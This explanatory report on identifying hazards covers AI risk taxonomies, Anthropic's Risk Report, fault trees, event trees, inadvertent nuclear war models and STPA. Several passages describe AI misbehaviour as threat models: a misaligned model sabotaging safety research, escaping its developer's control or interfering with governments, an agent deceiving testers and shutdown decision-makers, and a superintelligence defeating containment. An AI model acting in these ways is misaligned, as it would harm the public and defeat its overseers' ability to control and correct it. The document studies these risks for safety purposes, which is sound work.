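- **Capabilities** are the system's general abilities, such as reasoning, learning and acting autonomously.
- **Domain knowledge** is expertise that could enable harm, for example in the life sciences or software engineering.
- **Affordances** are the ways in which the system can interact with its environment. They depend on the tools and resources it has, who can use it and how its developer releases it.
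- **Impact domains** are the places where harm would occur, which the taxonomy divides into individuals, society and the biosphere.

Each category branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Under impact domains, for instance, the "societal" group includes one aspect for institutions and infrastructure and another for collective psychology. The project's website lists 18 impact-domain aspects, six for each of the three groups, but doesn't yet give examples of hazards. Assessors can therefore use the taxonomy to decide where to look, but they must work out the possible hazards themselves. War is not one of the published aspects, though an assessor could reach it through several of them.

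In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors consider whether each aspect is a *bottleneck*, meaning roughly that a harm depends on it and would become possible if the system had more of it. They also look at how aspects interact. For example, an AI model that knows a lot about software but can only answer questions is a different hazard from one that has the same knowledge and can also run programs, even though both would get the same score on a test of that knowledge.

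Assessors also look for harm that a technology could cause by working well or by working badly. For example, an attacker could use the results of a model that is good at finding software flaws, while a company that relies on a poor one might leave serious flaws in place. A developer who tests only for dangerous abilities would take a low score as good news and could miss the danger of relying on a poor tool.

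The assessors then connect the aspects into pathways. A pathway starts at a *source aspect* (a capability, domain knowledge or an affordance) and ends at a *terminal aspect* (an impact domain). The assessors search forwards from the source aspects and backwards from the terminal aspects, so one search may find a pathway that the other misses.

Test results help show which of these pathways are realistic. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors examining the risk of unauthorised access to sensitive information might first list possible routes, then test whether the system can exploit real weaknesses. The assessors place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions so that others can see where they disagree.

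That record may be the framework's main advantage. Like a HAZOP team's worksheet, it lets an outsider check which headings the assessors considered. It doesn't show that they found every hazard under each heading, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe the procedure as "sampling" the hazards near each aspect. They distinguish known gaps, such as abilities that might emerge suddenly, from dangers nobody has imagined, for which they recommend allowing an ample margin in the assessed risk. They acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety.

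### Anthropic's eight pathways

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an explicit claim that its own list of hazards was good enough. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as *misaligned* if that processing could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The analysis mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

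Anthropic identifies eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, which fall into four pairs. They concern interference with safety research, sabotage that would help future misaligned models, escape from the developer's control, and interference with other AI developers or governments. The company then divides the total harm it should expect from misalignment into three parts:

Expected harm = covered harm + uncovered harm + deliberately engineered harm

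Covered harm results from unintended misalignment that leads to catastrophe through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered harm also results from unintended misalignment but takes some other route. Engineered harm results from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

Most of the analysis concerns covered harm. Anthropic divides this further into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It breaks each part down into the probability that such misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

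The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls some of these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, so they are useful only if someone can estimate the quantities in them. For harm that isn't covered, that estimate depends on the seventh of Anthropic's eight main claims, headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company spends about two pages on this claim and about nine on its first, which concerns the models' ability to act covertly. Judging by their headings, the four limitations it lists for the whole analysis all concern the models' abilities and behaviour rather than missing pathways.

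Anthropic has shown only that its staff looked for other pathways and didn't think of any. This is some evidence that the list is complete, because they know the company's systems well and had good reason to look. How strong it is depends on how they searched and whether people with different assumptions would have come up with the same eight pathways.

Mowshowitz objects to using the list as a guide to dangers that aren't on it. Anthropic chose its eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each, so Mowshowitz thinks its success with those eight is weak evidence of how it would cope with an unexpected one. Similarly, a machine-learning model may do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones, so researchers test it on "held out" examples that they didn't use in training. Safeguards designed for one pathway might still block others, but Anthropic would need to show this separately.

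Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of its priority pathways. Its argument that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely therefore doesn't cover misalignment that could cause a catastrophe only through other pathways. Mowshowitz worries that definitions like this encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

Mowshowitz also criticises the focus on intentional harm, which excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' framework would look for these under incompetence. Mowshowitz cites a series of failures at OpenAI, another AI developer, that led up to a hack of the company Hugging Face. He regards most of the resulting harm as incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. The episode suggests that an AI system might corrupt safety research without aiming to, and that an analyst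 looking for deliberate sabotage could miss it.

Anthropic argues that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz also guesses that it is low, but he points out that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, even though cyberattacks are not one of its three threat models. This is a reason to doubt that the risks outside those models are negligible. Anthropic also raised its rating for February. Mowshowitz thinks "medium" might be more accurate, though he considers catastrophe in the near term unlikely.

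In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

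Those two judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it has gaps. But reviewers who see only a developer's own report can more easily find faults in its reasoning than pathways that depend on facts it leaves out.

### What an incomplete list can establish

Suppose that analysts estimate the probability of each pathway on a list, and that no two entries can describe the same catastrophe. If the estimates are correct, adding them gives a lower bound on the total risk:

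P(catastrophe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The two sides are equal only if the missing pathways have no chance of happening. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the listed pathways add up to 0.2%, the system exceeds that threshold whatever the analysts have missed. If they add up to 0.04%, the system may still exceed it, because the missing pathways could contribute more than the remaining 0.06%. An incomplete list can therefore justify stopping a release, but it can't justify going ahead without some other reason to think the missing pathways contribute little.

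When entries overlap, as they do in the MIT repository, adding their probabilities can count the same catastrophe twice. The sum may then exceed the true risk, so it can't be relied on even as a lower bound.

An argument that covers every pathway at once avoids the need for a complete list. The cosmic-ray evidence on vacuum decay applied to any way a collision might destroy the vacuum, including ways no physicist had thought of. An inability argument can do something similar for AI, but only for harms that analysts have already named, and only if every route to the harm requires the step that the model cannot perform.

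Without such an argument, analysts can at least look for signs that a list is incomplete. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques, since each directs attention to different things. If two teams work separately and produce lists with little in common, each has missed much of what the other found. Close agreement is more reassuring, though people with the same training may miss the same hazards.

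Even a good list can go out of date. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up, which could make pathways possible that weren't when the analysts did their work. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks repeatedly, starting before they train a model. In a survey they cite of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 94% agreed that companies should assess risks before training.

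## How do fault trees and event trees trace the routes to a catastrophe?

Engineers use fault trees and event trees to work out which combinations of hazards could cause a disaster, which a list of hazards doesn't show. For example, a reactor can withstand either a broken pipe or failed emergency pumps, but it may not withstand both. Fault trees work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and event trees work forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes.

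### How a fault tree works

The analyst begins with the *top event*, which is the outcome to avoid, and asks what could directly cause it. They then ask the same about each cause, stopping at *basic events*, such as a pump failing to start, that need no further analysis. *Gates* connect each event to the causes below it and show whether any one of them is enough (an OR gate) or all of them must occur (an AND gate).

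Here is a simplified tree for a reactor with two emergency pumps that draw water through a single valve:

- **The core melts** if both of these happen (AND):
  - a cooling pipe breaks
  - **emergency cooling fails**, for either of these reasons (OR):
    - the valve sticks shut
    - **both pumps fail** (AND):
      - pump 1 fails to start
      - pump 2 fails to start

A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any event would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets: a broken pipe with a stuck valve, and a broken pipe with two failed pumps. A broken pipe, a stuck valve and one failed pump would also melt the core, but that set isn't minimal because the broken pipe and stuck valve are enough without the pump failure.

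IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls an event a *single point of failure* if it is the only event in a minimal cut set. The reactor as a whole has none, but its emergency cooling does, because a stuck valve disables both pumps. An engineer can learn this from the tree without knowing any probabilities, and might decide to add a second valve before adding a third pump.

To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst works up from the bottom. The simplest formulas assume that the events are *independent*, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of another:

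AND gate: P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the chance that none of the causes occurs. When the causes' probabilities are small, the result is close to their sum.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the valve sticks one time in 1,000, and each pump fails one time in 100. Both pumps then fail together one time in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, and the core melts about 1.1 times in a million years. The valve accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that risk, though it is ten times as reliable as either pump.

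### When one cause disables everything

The two pumps may not be independent. They may come from the same factory, run on the same electricity supply and depend on the same maintenance crew. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one such shared weakness disables several parts at once.

If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump, both pumps fail together about one time in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the chance of a melted core roughly doubles. Adding a third pump hardly helps. All three would fail together one time in a million if they were independent, but the shared cause still disables them all about one time in 1,000.

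This happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, which engineers had designed to back each other up.

Analysts can add a shared cause to the tree as a basic event of its own, such as "the electricity supply fails". This works only for causes they have thought of. For the rest, they can use records of how often supposedly separate equipment has failed together.

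### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard in turn, depending on whether it works or fails. If the pipe breaks in the reactor described above, emergency cooling may work or fail, and if it fails, the containment building may hold or not. The table uses the doubled risk from the shared cause and an assumed one-in-ten chance that the building fails in a melt.

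| Emergency cooling | Containment building | Outcome | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The core survives | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | The core melts, but little radioactivity escapes | About 1.9 in a million |
| Fails | Fails | A large release | About 0.2 in a million |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, with each probability conditional on what has already happened. Ten yes-or-no questions could produce 1,024 paths, though some will be impossible.

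The two kinds of tree work well together because an event tree sets out the possible sequences, and a fault tree for each question in it gives the probability that the safeguard fails. A NASA (2016) presentation on this method shows an event tree whose branches end in success, loss of the mission or loss of the crew, with fault trees showing the causes.

A *bow-tie diagram* joins a fault tree of causes, on the left, to an event tree of consequences, on the right, with a critical event in the middle. Analysts also mark the barriers on each side. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for AI in which the critical event is humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left include red-teaming (having testers play the adversary), tools for interpreting the model, and limits on computing power. Those on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown and plans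 for responding to incidents.

The layout makes it easy to see where a pathway has no barrier, but it can also make barriers look more independent than they are. For example, an agent that could deceive the testers on the left might also deceive whoever must order the shutdown on the right.

### From missiles to reactors

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman, a US nuclear missile. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA estimated the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and the figure was unacceptably low. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), this discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after the *Challenger* space shuttle accident in 1986. In the meantime it relied on qualitative methods such as failure mode and effects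 analysis.

Jackson and colleagues describe the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study examined two plants in detail and extended the results to about 100.

The NRC later asked a Risk Assessment Review Group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but that the study understated the uncertainty. Its reasons included inadequate data and poor statistical treatment. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

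The reviewers had more confidence in the trees than in the numbers. They recommended that the NRC use the method more widely, and the agency responded with a manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened between the review and the manual. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's reactors lost the flow of water that normally carried away its heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water drained out as it would through a small broken pipe. A light in the control room made it seem that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

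The 1975 study had used its trees to identify this kind of accident before it happened. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was not giving this finding enough weight.

The accident did cast doubt on the study's estimate of how often cores melt. By 1979 US plants had run for roughly 450 reactor-years. If melts occurred once in 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of one by then was about 2%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, and the Three Mile Island reactor differed in design from the two in the study. But the accident is the sort of surprise to expect if the study understated its uncertainty.

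The operators' mistake is also difficult to represent in a tree. An analyst can more easily include someone who forgets to open a valve than someone who turns down a working safety system for what seems a good reason. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

### False alarms and nuclear war

The engineer Martin Hellman suggested applying the methods used for reactors to nuclear deterrence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied them to inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in what it believes is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and accidental or unauthorised launches.

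A warning passes through three stages in the US system, and Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's works in much the same way:

| Stage | What leads to it | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a launch | 43 to 255 a year in the US, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it | None or two a year in the US, 1977–83 |
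| Missile Attack Conference | Officers report high confidence, and leaders must decide whether to launch | None known in the US; a rough equivalent in Russia in 1995 |

In the Russian case, a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from a US submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. A Soviet satellite had raised another false alarm in 1983, but Barrett and colleagues class it as a second-stage alarm that went no further.

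The top event in the fault tree is a launch in response to a false alarm. An OR gate divides it into launches during a crisis and launches when tensions are low. In either case, an AND gate requires a serious false alarm, its promotion to the final stage and a decision to launch. Past alarms have had ordinary causes such as weather, wild animals and a faulty computer chip, but an alarm could also come from a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other country. A crisis adds another route, in which a first-stage alarm may be enough to lead to a launch if nobody explains it in time.

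False alarms recur, so the model uses yearly rates. An OR gate adds the rates of different kinds of alarm. An AND gate multiplies the rate of each kind by the probabilities of the further conditions. If alarms of type *i* occur *x*ᵢ times a year and lead to war only under conditions with probabilities *p*ᵢ₁, *p*ᵢ₂ and so on, the overall rate *x* is

*x* = *x*₁*p*₁₁*p*₁₂… + *x*₂*p*₂₁*p*₂₂… + …

The probability of at least one launch in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*xt*). For example, if there are two second-stage alarms a year, each has a 1% chance of reaching the leaders, and the leaders then have a one-in-three chance of launching, the rate *x* is 2 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 0.007 launches a year.

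In the model, the additional route in a crisis depends on the time available for a decision, *w*, and the average time it takes to explain an alarm, *y*. The probability that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*). In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (2013), Barrett and colleagues use 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. If the United States has about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, about 0.3% of alarms remain unexplained. For an apparent attack on Russia from a nearby submarine, they put the most likely decision time at effectively zero, so almost every alarm remains unexplained.

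The hardest number to estimate is the chance that leaders would launch, because none ever has. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for past cases in which leaders had faced the decision. For periods of low tension they had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, and that decision not to launch lowered the average probability from a half to a third. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average stayed at a half. These figures are high because there is so little evidence, and they directly affect the result.

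Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average probability of inadvertent war was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%. 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If the risk stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of war over that time would be about 1% at the lower figure and about 97% at the upper.

About half the average risk came from periods of low tension. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm at such times, the median fell to 0.3%, and the range widened to between 0.001% and 5%.

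The model treats the warning systems as having been in place since about 1975, and 37 years without an inadvertent war are statistically compatible with any annual risk up to about 8%, so the historical record rules out very little of the model's estimated range. Barrett and colleagues also compare their median with Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year. The agreement is weak support for their estimate, because Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all causes and theirs covers only inadvertent war.

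The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both lowered their alert levels half the time without the other being able to tell when, the median would fall to 0.5%. Errors that affect both estimates equally don't change which precaution ranks higher. The comparison still depends on other assumptions, including that neither measure creates a new danger.

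Barrett and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, apart from the dependencies built into the tree. The tree has separate branches for crisis and calm, which accounts for one important common cause: a crisis makes officers more ready to believe an alarm and leaders more ready to act on it. But the model treats crises as coming from outside, so a false alarm can't start one. Barrett and colleagues also assume that terrorists don't time an attack to coincide with a crisis, though they acknowledge this may be wrong. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, while pathways missing from the tree could make the total too low. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

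### A fault tree for superintelligence

Two of the same researchers later drew a fault tree for a catastrophe with no historical data. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself, a process called takeoff. The resulting superintelligence has enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

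The upper part of the tree has six conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to any of these. They explained that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They also expected the tree to change, because the subject was young. They considered quantification an important task for the future. Meanwhile, they thought the tree could help people see where the main uncertainties lie, which early signs to watch for and where they might intervene.

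The result would be very sensitive to the probability assigned to each condition. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about 53%.

Critics argue that long chains of conditions make an outcome look less likely than it is, an error sometimes called the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may give each step a moderate probability without considering how much more likely it becomes once the earlier steps have happened. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, an AI might cause a catastrophe without improving itself, which would make the first two conditions unnecessary.

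A fault tree can include alternatives as OR branches, and Barrett and Baum's has many. In their tree, a seed AI might have a new design, imitate an entire human brain or be of some other type. Attempts to make its goals safe might fail because the theory was wrong, programmers made a mistake or an adversary interfered. Several parts of the tree also have a branch labelled "other".

This answers only part of the objection. An OR gate below one of the six conditions adds ways to meet that condition, which is still required. To include a catastrophe without self-improvement, the tree would need an OR gate at the top with a new branch beneath it. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other kinds of AI scenario could cause great harm, but deliberately limit their tree to those involving self-improvement. The tree's probability, if anyone could calculate it, would therefore cover only one family of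 pathways.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the gates. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including stable goals and openness to correction. If any one of these is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, so the gate should be OR. They label the gate "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which case is true. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is about 6% with an AND gate and about 94% with an OR gate.

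Their description of containment shows how easy it is to confuse "or" with "and" in a fault tree. They first write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing it. If each safeguard failed independently one time in ten, the first version would give a 19% chance of failure and the second 1%.

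### How well trees fit AI

An engineer unsure about a gate in a reactor's fault tree can check the plans to see whether one pump is enough, but AI researchers may have nothing equivalent to check. Touzet and colleagues suggest a tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR targeting of persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. By the usual rules of logic, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election. Touzet and colleagues presumably mean that the fakes must also exist and go undetected, but researchers would still have to find out which combinations are sufficient.

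Vesely and colleagues considered it futile to analyse a system that nobody could clearly identify. They gave the plumbing in a house as an example of a system that can be identified, and the levels of hell in Dante's *Inferno* as one that can't. They advised analysts to break a system down only as far as the components for which they could obtain failure data. For an AI model, whose internal logic nobody has fully mapped, that may mean stopping at the model itself. Analysts can put a basic event such as "the model deceives its operators" into a tree, but the tree then doesn't explain how the deception would come about.

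Fault trees and event trees suit the safeguards around a model better than the model itself, because people designed the safeguards. An analyst can use a tree to find which combinations of failures in access controls, monitoring software and shutdown procedures would leave a dangerous action unchecked. Safeguards can also share a common cause of failure. If a developer uses one copy of a model to do a task and another to check the work, both may make the same mistake, just as two pumps from a faulty batch may both fail.

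The abilities of an AI model also tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at creating malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection. They find that most current risk models treat such abilities as independent, which is rarely justified. When every step in a chain must succeed, this assumption usually understates the risk. If an attack has five steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each, independence gives a 3% chance of completing all five. If the model can complete either every step or none, the chance is 50%.

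Repeated attempts can depend on each other as well. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone sending fraudulent emails can learn from the first 100 failures before trying again. Treating every attempt as independent will therefore underestimate the chance of eventual success.

Analysts can represent these connections explicitly, but they then need many more numbers. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it, can require even more numbers. An event with ten yes-or-no influences has 1,024 possible combinations, each of which may need its own probability. Experts would have to estimate most of these by judgement, so Jackson and colleagues see a good case for keeping models small.

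Change over time is also hard to represent in these trees. An event tree needs a recognisable start, such as a broken pipe. The release of an AI model can serve as one, but most of what matters may happen gradually afterwards, as people come to rely on the model and attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one attack against one set of defences. Ordinary fault trees also can't contain loops, so an analyst has to leave out any feedback. That would omit much of what is important about an arms race, in which each side's fear increases the other's.

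Some catastrophes may not involve a failure. An analyst who searched the railways of 1914 for faulty parts would have found nothing to put at the bottom of the fault tree.

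## How are dangers found when no single part fails?

Machines can also cause disasters while every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had leg sensors to detect touchdown and software that then switched off the descent engines. The sensors normally gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software's written requirements didn't mention this. The engineers had also set this software to start early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

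Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls such events *component interaction accidents*. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) describes a milder one from Washington State. A car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device, and they couldn't drive off at the other end. The device worked as its makers intended, and it caused no trouble on land.

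Analysts who use older methods such as fault trees usually study the parts of a system separately and then combine the results. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, points out that this works only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system and there are no feedback loops. It works for calculating a machine's weight, but safety depends on how the parts affect each other, so a system can be unsafe even if all its parts are completely reliable. Leveson developed a method for finding at least some potential accidents in advance, though some theorists think accidents in complex systems are unavoidable.

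### Safety as a matter of control

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control. A *controller* is a person, an organisation or a program that directs something else. It issues commands, or *control actions*, and receives *feedback* about their effects. It also has a *process model*, its picture of whatever it controls, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong.

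In 2012 an airliner landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that switches in its landing gear didn't register the weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers, which slow a plane down, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers were working and increased engine power to stop sooner. Instead the plane sped up and hit an embankment. The pilots and the automatic system both had a wrong process model, since the pilots thought the reversers were open and the system treated the plane as still in the air.

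### The four steps

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA in 2005 on the country's Ballistic Missile Defense System, which launches interceptors to destroy incoming missiles. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the procedure with a fictional interceptor system.

Analysts begin by defining losses and hazards. A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as deaths or a failed mission. STPA defines a *hazard* more narrowly than other methods do, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Uncooled fuel in a reactor would count as a hazard, but the mere presence of fuel would not. In the interceptor example, the hazard is an accidental launch. Analysts then turn each hazard into a *safety constraint*, in this case that the system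 must not launch an interceptor by accident.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of all the controllers with arrows for control actions and feedback. In the example, commanders train and instruct operators, who direct the fire-control software. The software sends commands to a launch station, which controls the interceptor's onboard computer. Feedback travels the other way, as reports, screen displays and test results.

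The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. Analysts take each control action in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for "fire enable", a command from the software that prepares the launch station to fire:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Applied to "fire enable" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it | Nothing can launch, so this doesn't contribute to an accidental launch |
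| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The station becomes ready to fire although there is no threat |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A late command only causes a delay, but an early one leaves more time for an accident. If "fire disable" arrives first, the station may stay ready when it shouldn't |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | Not applicable, because the command is a single signal |

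Analysts wait until the last step to ask whether any of these things could really happen. They then build *loss scenarios* to explain how each unsafe control action might come about. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe four kinds of causes to look for. The controller may behave wrongly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may never arrive, or the thing it controls may not respond properly.

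In the interceptor example, the software should enable firing only if an operator has given permission and the system is tracking at least one active target. Operators choose the rules for when a target stops being active. The designers hadn't properly considered what would happen if an operator switched off all the rules. Old targets would then remain active indefinitely, and an operator who gave permission by mistake would make the station ready to fire when there was no real target. Launching an interceptor would take further errors, but no equipment would have to fail.

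### The missile defence analysis

The real system combined ship-based sensors, early-warning radars, a command network and interceptors on the ground. The military had developed many of these separately, and each had its own safety programme. The agency wanted to know what risks remained when they worked together.

According to Leveson's slides, two people who didn't know the system did the analysis in five months, shortly before deployment and field testing. They found so many ways an interceptor could launch by accident that the agency delayed deployment by six months. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* adds that earlier analyses, including extensive work on the individual components, had missed some of these pathways. Some involved a failed component, while others could occur even when every component met its requirements.

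In a more restrained account, Pereira and colleagues report that managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan how to reduce the others. They don't say how many pathways the analysts found or mention a delay, so the six-month figure depends on the account of Leveson, who invented the method. The details of the real system are secret, so outsiders can't judge how likely any of the pathways was. Even so, the agency had good reason to take them seriously, because one accidental launch could have been disastrous.

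Leveson also cites comparisons with other methods. Engineers from MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found every cause that a fault tree analysis had identified, plus others involving software and human error. In an experiment for the nuclear power industry, analysts applied STPA and four older methods to a plant without knowing about an accident that had already happened there. Only STPA identified the accident. Finding a real accident is a better test than counting causes, since a longer list may contain more trivial ones, but one accident is a small sample. Leveson says that hundreds of evaluations have all favoured STPA, which would be more convincing if they came from people with no connection to the method.

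Finding a pathway doesn't guarantee that anyone will block it. Two US Navy escort vessels with automatic positioning collided twice during tests. Leveson's team used STPA and found scenarios that fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis had missed. An admiral rejected the findings, saying the Navy's usual risk assessments had worked for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, a vessel hit a submarine in one of the ways the team had described.

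### Google's pilot

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services in a pilot that took only a modest amount of staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google's account of the pilot concluded that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the account's two authors, John Thomas of MIT, also teaches the method, but the incidents were real.

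In an article for USENIX, Google engineers use a 2021 outage to show what such an analysis can find. Google had a program that monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the allowance of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program once received a usage figure for an important service that was far too low, and calculated a new allowance to match. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

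The program had followed its instructions correctly. Engineers had worked hard on how it calculated allowances, but understood less about where its usage figures came from. The USENIX article reports that feedback is often less well understood than commands in the systems Google has analysed. Leveson's definition of a hazard is useful here because the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before any harm occurred, and engineers who had known to look for that state could have corrected it.

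Google has since found hundreds of scenarios with STPA, and each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' time. Google taught its first STPA class in 2021, to 40 employees, according to its training page, *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. It was still using the method in March 2026, when Thomas, Klein and Holthaus taught STPA at a workshop with examples from software outages (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

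### AI developers

Mylius argues that unless developers search for hazards systematically, their safety case can't show with high certainty that they have missed no significant risk. In 2025, AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

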